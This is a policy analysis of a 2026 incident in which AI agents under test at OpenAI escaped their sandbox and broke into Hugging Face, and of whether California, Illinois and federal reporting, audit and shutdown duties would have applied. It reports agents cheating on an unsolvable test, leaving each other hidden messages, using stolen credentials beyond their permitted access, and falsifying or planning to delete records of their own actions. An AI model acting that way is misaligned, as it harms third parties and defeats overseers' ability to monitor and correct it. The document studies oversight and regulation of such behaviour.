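In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. SB 1047 probably would have required a report, but reporting would not necessarily have stopped the attack. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave weeks earlier and let testing continue, and most of the missing duties would still have let the company decide whether to continue.

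### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The test's creators say 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

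The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. None of this improved their scores. They had already found answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but wrongly believed that the program would also check their methods.

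Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Its staff linked the two the next day, and OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July.

### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He did not specify which threshold. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

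He may have meant the size of the model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show whether either model met the compute threshold. In June 2024 the most advanced models used about a tenth of the law's 10²⁶ operations. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it grew sixteenfold in two years, to about 1.6 × 10²⁶. By this rough estimate, both models could plausibly have been above the threshold, though not by much.

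If they were, the answer depends on the four kinds of critical safety incident in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces:

1. Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to injury. OpenAI's summary of the attack lists credentials, code and data, but no weights, and nobody has reported an injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but nothing suggests losses anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
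3. Loss of control that causes injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents for days, but again there was no injury.
4. Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to elicit it.

The first three duties clearly don't apply, but the fourth might. Wijk and colleagues found that agents did extensive research on how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record differ from what they did, although only in small experiments. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the company. That distinction is weak, because a company relies on such records to find out what its agents have done.

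SB 53's exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because it applies only to deception, and only when the test is meant to produce it. ExploitGym measures hacking, and its instructions limited agents to one specified weakness in the target software. It wasn't designed to test whether models would deceive their developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The background paper for the hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves deception out of its summary of reportable incidents.

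It is harder to say whether the deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and a court could decide either way. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the falsified records were small tests, and the company had deliberately removed safeguards that it uses in its products.

Snow also spoke 16 days before the evidence about falsified records became public. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the statement doesn't address the deception clause. OpenAI seems to have shared the state's reading, because it asked California in August to extend the law to models in training and evaluation.

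### Would SB 1047 have required a report?

SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Two of these describe the break-in well, and neither required an injury: a model autonomously doing something no user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

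The break-in would probably have been reportable under SB 1047, if the bill covered the model. The bill's critical harms included large-scale damage from crimes that a model committed on its own, and hundreds of unsupervised agents with stolen credentials on the open internet seem to raise that risk. OpenAI's best counterargument would have been that the attack revealed a danger without increasing it, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid and the agents were trying to get test answers.

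Coverage is less certain than under SB 53 because the bill covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. A model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations would have met that test only if the compute cost more than about 62 cents per 10¹⁸ operations.

The bill's exemptions for training and reasonable evaluation applied to the ban on using a dangerous model, not to the reporting duty. They would have let OpenAI run ExploitGym on a model too dangerous to release, which makes sense because a developer has to test a model to find out how dangerous it is. But a judge could have doubted that it was "reasonable" to restart a hacking test two days after finding that agents had taken over part of the system containing them.

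OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. The table shows when a report would have been due if the reporting duty had started at each of those points. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the deadlines come from SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

| What OpenAI's staff learned | Date | Due after 72 hours (SB 1047) | Due after 15 days (SB 53 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
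| Agents are leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 29 May | About 10 June |
| A security alert traces suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents have gained administrator control of a shared internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

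The state would have learned very little from a report on the attack itself, because OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. SB 1047's reporting duty could have been useful for the earlier events, since all three 72-hour deadlines would have fallen before the main intrusion began on 11 July.

Even so, reports probably would not have prevented the break-in. A different team had seen the first signs in May, and the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. They might well have concluded that nothing had increased the risk of mass casualties. OpenAI had also blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing by 7 July, so it could honestly have reported on 8 July that it had fixed the problem. The Attorney General would have had three days to disagree, with no specialist staff to help.

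New York's original RAISE Act, which had a similar definition, might also have required a report. It would have been in force since March 2026 without the amendment that Hochul negotiated.

### Would the earlier draft of SB 53 have caught it?

The missing duties would probably have applied, for two reasons. First, the July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that caused property loss, not only death or injury. Hugging Face had private code taken and had to clean up its servers, although lawyers could argue about whether copied code and staff time count as property loss. Second, the draft covered deception without requiring proof of a higher catastrophic risk, which is the most doubtful step in the argument under the enacted law.

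Third, the draft would have required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under its safety framework once it had finished investigating. If that review found that the research model had reached a new threshold, OpenAI would have had to report it, though perhaps months after the attack.

The draft's 15-day deadline would have made it less useful as a warning than SB 1047. A report on the May events might have come in time, but those events had caused no obvious loss. A report on the June alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

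### Could a shutdown duty have stopped the agents?

OpenAI could already shut the agents down. It took the compromised service offline on 5 July, began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and then deactivated the research model. The model apparently stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled, so switching it off would have ended the attack even though the agents had gained access to machines elsewhere. A law requiring the ability to shut agents down would have added nothing, because for most of July nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

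The June alert is more troubling. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the internal service to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

SB 1047 could most plausibly have prevented the break-in through its requirement that a developer's safety protocol describe the conditions for a full shutdown. If OpenAI had promised to halt any model whose agents reached the internet without permission, its staff would have had a written rule to apply in late May, and ignoring it would have broken the law. But the bill let each company choose its own conditions, and a company that didn't expect its agents to behave this way could easily have written something vaguer.

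### Audits and the METR investigation

SB 1047's auditors would have examined internal testing where it fell under the developer's safety protocol or its cybersecurity duties. They could not have been expected to find the software flaws that the agents used, some of which even the software's makers did not know about. They might have noticed that one team's discovery did not reach the people responsible for security, or that nobody had clear instructions about when to stop a test.

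Whether an SB 1047 audit came before the break-in would have depended on luck, since a company could have had its first one in the autumn of 2026. The audits in the SB 53 draft were still years away. An audit would have been more likely to help after the break-in, when an auditor with a legal right to the documents could have asked why testing continued.

Instead, the investigation was voluntary. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on 29 July. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

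OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. It also let them question nine of its researchers. When they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back and supplied more. They began eight days after OpenAI's announcement, much sooner than an annual audit would have.

But OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, almost all of them about the agents. The agreement left out:

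- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated it
- whether its planned fixes were adequate

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. The investigators could not run the main research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer run it either.

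The company could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report except a general description of the terms. They write that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

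An SB 1047 auditor would have had nearly the opposite assignment. The law would have set the auditor's questions, which concerned the company's compliance and management. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents but probably would not have read a thousand transcripts to work out why agents joined an attack.

The public now knows much more about how the agents reasoned than about how OpenAI made decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 1047, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but barely discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed the June decision and conceded that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Still, a company is least likely to volunteer access to the evidence that embarrasses it most, which is a good argument for making some access compulsory.

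METR also wants deeper access for future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this would include searching training data to see how often similar incidents happened before. SB 1047 gave auditors a right to what they needed to check compliance, but that right might not have covered such searches.

### Liability

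The Attorney General might have had a case for penalties under SB 1047, because the agents copied private code and the bill counted theft of property as sufficient harm. The state would still have had to show that OpenAI broke one of the bill's rules, for example by ignoring its own protocol, and that the violation led to the theft.

Hugging Face can sue under ordinary law but has chosen to cooperate with OpenAI. That makes the state's power to sue more important, because a victim may prefer a good relationship with a large AI company to a lawsuit. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation under existing laws.

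### Would federal reports have shown the risk?

Executive Order 14110 would have covered this kind of test more directly than any of the state bills. It required companies to report red-team results on whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which is what ExploitGym measures.

The training runs that produced the research model began in May and June 2026. If they were large enough, OpenAI would have had to report them in its 15 April quarterly notice. Officials could have asked how OpenAI protected its systems, and the answers might have arrived around the time of the first warning signs. The next notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack ended.

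In its answers, OpenAI would probably have described the test environment as secure, as it then believed it to be. Officials could have learned from the answers that the company's models were good at hacking, but Anthropic's Mythos had already shown this about frontier models in April. Commerce could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing.

The voluntary system that replaced the order would have been no better, because it concerns models awaiting release, and neither of these was.

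### Wiener's claim and his opponents' replies

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about the reporting duty, though he is not a neutral judge, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. In July, after the break-in became public, he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

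A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Calvin argued that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take measures against a loss of control. These claims are larger than Wiener's and harder to test, because they assume that the state would have used the extra time well. Under the bill, the Government Operations Agency would not have had to issue its audit rules until January 2027.

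Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, replied that the criticism ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Her reply doesn't contradict Wiener, because SB 53 did not produce a report and officials cannot update its definitions without the legislature. Snow said at the hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with lawmakers on any changes needed.

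In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it hypothetical. After the break-in, most of them declined to comment or did not respond, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets. Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better and called for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behavior. His focus on training has some support, since OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. But Congress has not created such an institute, so state rules were the only ones available in July 2026.

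### How much can one incident prove?

The break-in shows that SB 53, as California reads it, can fail to cover an autonomous attack on another company. But one incident cannot show how often such attacks happen, or whether SB 1047's benefits would have justified its costs.

The break-in also cannot show whether the next one will be equally mild or much worse. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning shot "we get". This incident alone is weak evidence for that forecast.

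Other cases suggest that the break-in was not a freak event, though they had different causes. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked outside systems during testing. Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. This happened because a test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, not because the models had escaped, so a rule about containing agents would also have needed to cover human error.

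Anthropic found those cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This is a problem for every version of the reporting duty, because the deadlines in SB 1047 and SB 53 start only once a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened.

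## Which dropped duties have come back?

Of the main duties that American lawmakers dropped, only the independent audit has returned as a legal requirement. Illinois enacted one in July 2026, and it starts in 2028. No state has revived SB 1047's shutdown duty, its ban on dangerous releases or its power to sue for damages. California set up a system of outside assessors that developers may choose to use. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in outside evaluators, but both companies can remove material from what the evaluators publish.

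### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, closely follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Its main addition is an annual audit for "large frontier developers", which it defines using SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

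The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with section 10 of the act. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments
- regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework

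The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections of the act, so the auditor does not have to examine them. This omission is strange because the act lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of Illinois's rules only if that standard requires audits that cover incident reporting. California and New York also accept an equivalent federal standard, but as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, only Illinois requires it to include audits.

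The auditor must explain any material deviation from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

An auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents about how a company protects its model weights, but an auditor without copies would find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

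Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. Officials can ask for the report, but the company may redact that version too, so nobody in government has a right to read the whole thing. (Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law if officials hold one. The drafters evidently thought that officials might get one some other way, perhaps in a lawsuit.)

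The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before employees use it, then skips the test for two models. The auditor should discover this, and the company would have to publish the finding unless it could justify a redaction, but it would not have to adopt any of the auditor's recommendations. The company might owe $4 million for the two violations, which is less than 1% of any covered company's revenue.

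The framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that month would have almost no compliance to examine. The first report on a full year can't appear before 2029. The House proposal of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, so if it passed in early 2027, there might be no audits until 2030.

### How the audit differs from the ones lawmakers deleted

The Illinois audit is closer to the one that California's legislators cut from SB 53 than to the one in SB 1047.

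| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits start | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | All the main duties, including the shutdown capability and the ban on dangerous releases | The developer's own safety protocol | The developer's own framework and its disclosures |
| What the public sees | Redacted report | Anonymized information in an annual state report | Summary and redacted report |
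| What the state receives | Redacted report, with the full one on request | High-level summary | Redacted report |
| Vague promises | Protocol had to be detailed enough to check | Auditor had to point them out | No specific rule |
| Fines for auditors | For knowingly misrepresenting findings | Up to $10,000 | None |

Illinois starts its audits two years earlier than the SB 53 draft would have and gives the public much more information, but its act is weak on vague commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but warns that several developers' frameworks contain commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. An Illinois auditor could point out such wording, but the act doesn't require it. Legislators could have copied the SB 53 draft's instruction to identify unclear passages,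 which would have added very little burden for companies.

As with the SB 53 draft, a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, raised this problem when Pritzker signed it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wants outsiders to judge how risky the models are and whether they are ready for release.

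The audit will probably matter beyond Illinois. Large developers sell the same models nationwide, and one framework can satisfy all three states. An Illinois auditor would therefore check much the same promises that SB 53 requires a company to keep in California, and California's Attorney General could read the published report.

### Votes and supporters

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 52–5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The five senators who voted against it were Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

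OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* attributes some of the momentum to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, presumably OpenAI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs listed independent audits among three core elements that every state should adopt. He also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, so OpenAI was endorsing compliance checks, not state testing of its models.

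Trade groups, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit duty. They argued that it was premature without certified auditors, agreed methods or safety standards. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

Andreessen Horowitz raised the same objection against SB 1047 in 2024. It is weaker against SB 315, which mainly requires auditors to check whether a company kept its own promises and gives them about a year and a half to prepare. But the trade groups have a point about the act's wording, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards hardly exist yet for AI safety, and the act assigns nobody to write them. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have issued binding rules. The NYU center suggests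 that Illinois's emergency management agency could at least publish non-binding guidance.

### What Illinois did not restore

Illinois legislators combined New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with the narrow definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. Governor Pritzker signed the act five days before OpenAI's agents began their main attack on Hugging Face. If Illinois officials interpret the definition as California officials did, a similar attack in 2027 would not be reportable in Illinois either.

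Illinois's law protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's. From January 2027, employees who work on critical safety risks can warn the state about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. Like SB 53, the law excludes contractors and other employees from this protection, though they keep their rights under Illinois's general whistleblower law.

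California also requires regular summaries of internal risk, which partly replace the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. But developers do not have to announce training runs in advance, and no state collects reports on large computing clusters.

On liability, an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone in the opposite direction by limiting when people could sue developers over the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A company would have qualified for this protection if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

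SB 315 contains no such shield. It gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights alone. The audits may help them, since Cooley warns companies that the findings could become evidence in lawsuits. An audit report would make it easier for a victim to show that a company had ignored its own rules. SB 1047 would have given victims this advantage, among others. It would also have let the state seek damages, and Illinois has no equivalent provision.

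### California's assessors and auditors

California's legislature passed two bills on outside assessment of AI in 2026. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The agency will also convene working groups to identify safety standards and good ways to evaluate AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

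AB 1405 would require the auditors themselves to register and to meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane (2026) reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the bill had passed the legislature by 9 September and was on its way to Newsom. OpenAI endorsed both bills in the same piece.

Neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire anyone. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says it carries out one of the main recommendations of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The bill does cover the same subject as that recommendation, because the report called for independent people to examine the models. The Illinois audit doesn't require such an examination.

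The Illinois and California laws may work better together than separately. Illinois requires audits from 2028 but doesn't say who should write the standards for auditors. California has begun work on standards and qualifications for assessors but doesn't require assessments. An assessor approved in California could later seek work on Illinois audits. California could also make assessments compulsory once it has enough qualified assessors, though SB 813 doesn't commit it to doing so. Waiting until then would answer the complaint that mandatory audits are premature.

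OpenAI wrote that it would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, because federal officials could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. It also supports independent audits in a frontier safety bill that Massachusetts is considering.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law.

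OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defined these as behavior that might get a model past another organization's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

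The definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well and wouldn't have required proof of an injury or a higher risk of catastrophe. But the August wording is about monitoring and doesn't mention reports to the state. In September, Lehane said OpenAI had sought, in California, prompt written notice to "affected parties" when a model breaks into another organization's systems and materially accesses, alters or destroys those systems or the organization's confidential information.

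Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to write to Hugging Face, but not necessarily to any official. The notice would have changed little in July, since OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. The monitoring requirement looks more useful, because OpenAI's own alarm came six days after the attack ended. Neither the notice nor the definition clearly covers the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI, though SB 1047's wider definition of an incident might have covered them.

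Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already tightened its security for training and testing, which the company said required "substantial engineering work", and notes that such safeguards can be expensive. A law that imposed similar costs on competitors would suit OpenAI. That is a reason to read the proposed wording carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal a bad one, since every developer that tests hacking ability runs a similar risk.

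No amendment appears to have followed. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's session ended. In November, *Trust but Verify* still said that California needed, among other things, to get the government enough information about serious incidents. Lehane wrote that OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still working out which ones to include.

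### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

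OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

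These evaluators can study whether a model is dangerous as well as whether the company kept its promises, while an Illinois auditor will probably check only the promises. They also began work more than a year before the Illinois duty starts. METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger than the assessors' at OpenAI, because people with an employee's access can follow an unexpected lead more easily than people working to an agreed scope. An agreed scope also limited the Hugging Face investigation.

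The power to redact can matter a lot even when a company uses it for a respectable reason. In November, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic's AI research had become. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore had to take much of the support for METR's conclusion on trust.

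The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government and have legal powers. METR doesn't work for the government and has no such powers, and presumably Anthropic could end the arrangement or decline to renew it. The Illinois audit is narrower, but a company that refuses it breaks the law.

### Weaker promises to pause

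Some companies opened up to outsiders, but several also loosened their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly rates nine leading AI companies, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. KQED reported the finding in July, after the Hugging Face break-in became public.

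These promises to pause matter more than they did in 2023 because California now requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. A promise to pause is therefore legally binding while it remains in a framework, which is the closest American law comes to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. A company can still remove the promise by revising its framework, and Illinois will allow the same. An auditor could then find a developer fully compliant even if it continued past a danger level at which it had once promised to stop.

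A company that weakens its promise to pause may still do so. Fortune reports that in August OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. It also voluntarily disclosed that the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds, a kind of event that legislators had removed from SB 53's reporting duty.

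In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work when continuing posed an "unacceptable safety risk", and that its framework required this. OpenAI also made an evaluation of Astra mandatory before wider internal use. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, and it can rewrite the framework.

### The lost duties in December 2026

The table covers the United States. The EU's AI Act still requires reports of serious incidents, and companies that sign its Code of Practice promise not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

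| Lost duty | Has it returned? | Where | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting on training runs, security and red-team results | Only in part | Early access to models under the June 2026 federal order; summaries of internal risk in California, with Illinois to follow | Federal access is voluntary; state summaries are binding |
| Third-party audit | Yes, from 2028 | Illinois | Binding |
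| | In other forms | California's assessors; evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Shutdown capability | No | Nowhere | Neither |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | No | Ordinary negligence law still applies | Neither |
| Ban on dangerous releases | Only as company promises | Developers' safety frameworks | Voluntary to make, but binding in California while published |
| Wide incident reporting | No | OpenAI is developing its own framework for reporting misbehavior by its models | Voluntary |

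## Why were these duties dropped?

A change of president ended the federal reporting duty. California and New York cut their duties without any change of government. Industry pressure explains more of those cuts than anything else, though most of the evidence is circumstantial. Four other explanations fit some of the cases: the threat of federal preemption, flaws in the duties themselves, a shortage of auditors, and the belief that disclosure should come before stricter rules. Audit requirements are the best test of these explanations, because California and New York deleted them in 2025 and Illinois enacted them in 2026.

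### A change of government

Presidents can revoke executive orders, so an unsympathetic new president is likely to end duties that depend on them, but not duties set by statute.

*New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, a lobbying group whose members include universities, had opposed Executive Order 14110. But Trump revoked the order along with 77 other actions, so he probably didn't need an AI lobby to persuade him.

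New presidents don't always cancel their predecessors' orders. Biden kept Trump's January 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers and based a proposed rule on it. Biden's officials could have made the reporting duty harder to remove by finishing the Commerce Department's rule on quarterly reports, because Trump's officials would then have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it.

That explanation doesn't fit the other cases. Newsom vetoed a bill that his own party had passed, and Hochul rewrote one. In May 2026 Trump postponed his own order on early access to models, then signed a narrower version.

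### Who lobbied, and what they spent

If companies caused the cuts, we would expect them to have asked for them, had access to the people who made them, and got more cuts where they pushed harder. There is plenty of evidence that they asked and had access.

The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025). Eight members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto it. Wiener called their letter "very odd" and said that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other state bills.

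The table shows what some companies and groups spent on lobbying and advertising. The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024), CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

| Who | When | Amount | What it paid for |
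|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July to September 2024 | $10.7 million | All its California lobbying |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Nearly $140,000 | All its California lobbying, in its first year of it |
| Meta | 2025 | At least $4.6 million | All its California lobbying |
| Google | 2025 | Over $3.5 million | California lobbying on technology budgets and generative AI |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Over $200,000 | All its California lobbying |
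| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $155,000 | All its California lobbying |
| American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs | 2025, up to October | Over $250,000 | Contracts with New York lobbying firms |
| American Innovators Network | June to October 2025 | Over $100,000 | Online ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills |

Most of these sums cover much more than frontier AI. LAist reports that Google's filing for the summer of 2024 lists more than 30 bills with no breakdown of spending by bill. Google was also fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news outlets. On 13 September 2024, it gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislature had finished voting on SB 1047 two weeks earlier, so the money can't have changed that vote, though it may have won Google goodwill for the next bill.

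Companies put far more money into elections. In July 2025 Meta gave $20 million to a new California committee that supports candidates who favor fewer AI rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that both groups started before the September amendments to SB 53. In December, while Hochul was deciding on the RAISE Act, Leading the Future ran an ad attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

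Some contact between industry and legislators was open and fairly ordinary. Wiener's spokesman said that Anthropic gave technical help on SB 53 and that Wiener talked with TechNet. Bores sent the companies most affected by the RAISE Act an early draft in 2024 and a second draft that December. He told Transformer that some groups replied in detail, while Californian venture capital groups sent nothing and later paid for the campaign against the bill.

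People on both sides of the argument helped Hochul raise money. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her in October 2025 that brought in nearly $250,000. The president of Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, later helped her raise money in San Francisco. Her spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions.

Google also gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at Wiener's request in June 2025. Wiener added the safety rules to SB 53 the following month, so the donation does not appear to have made him more lenient.

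In Europe, the drafters' notes on developers' objections to the Code of Practice are good evidence of what developers wanted as a group, but they don't show what any one company spent or said in private.

### Did the lobbying change the texts?

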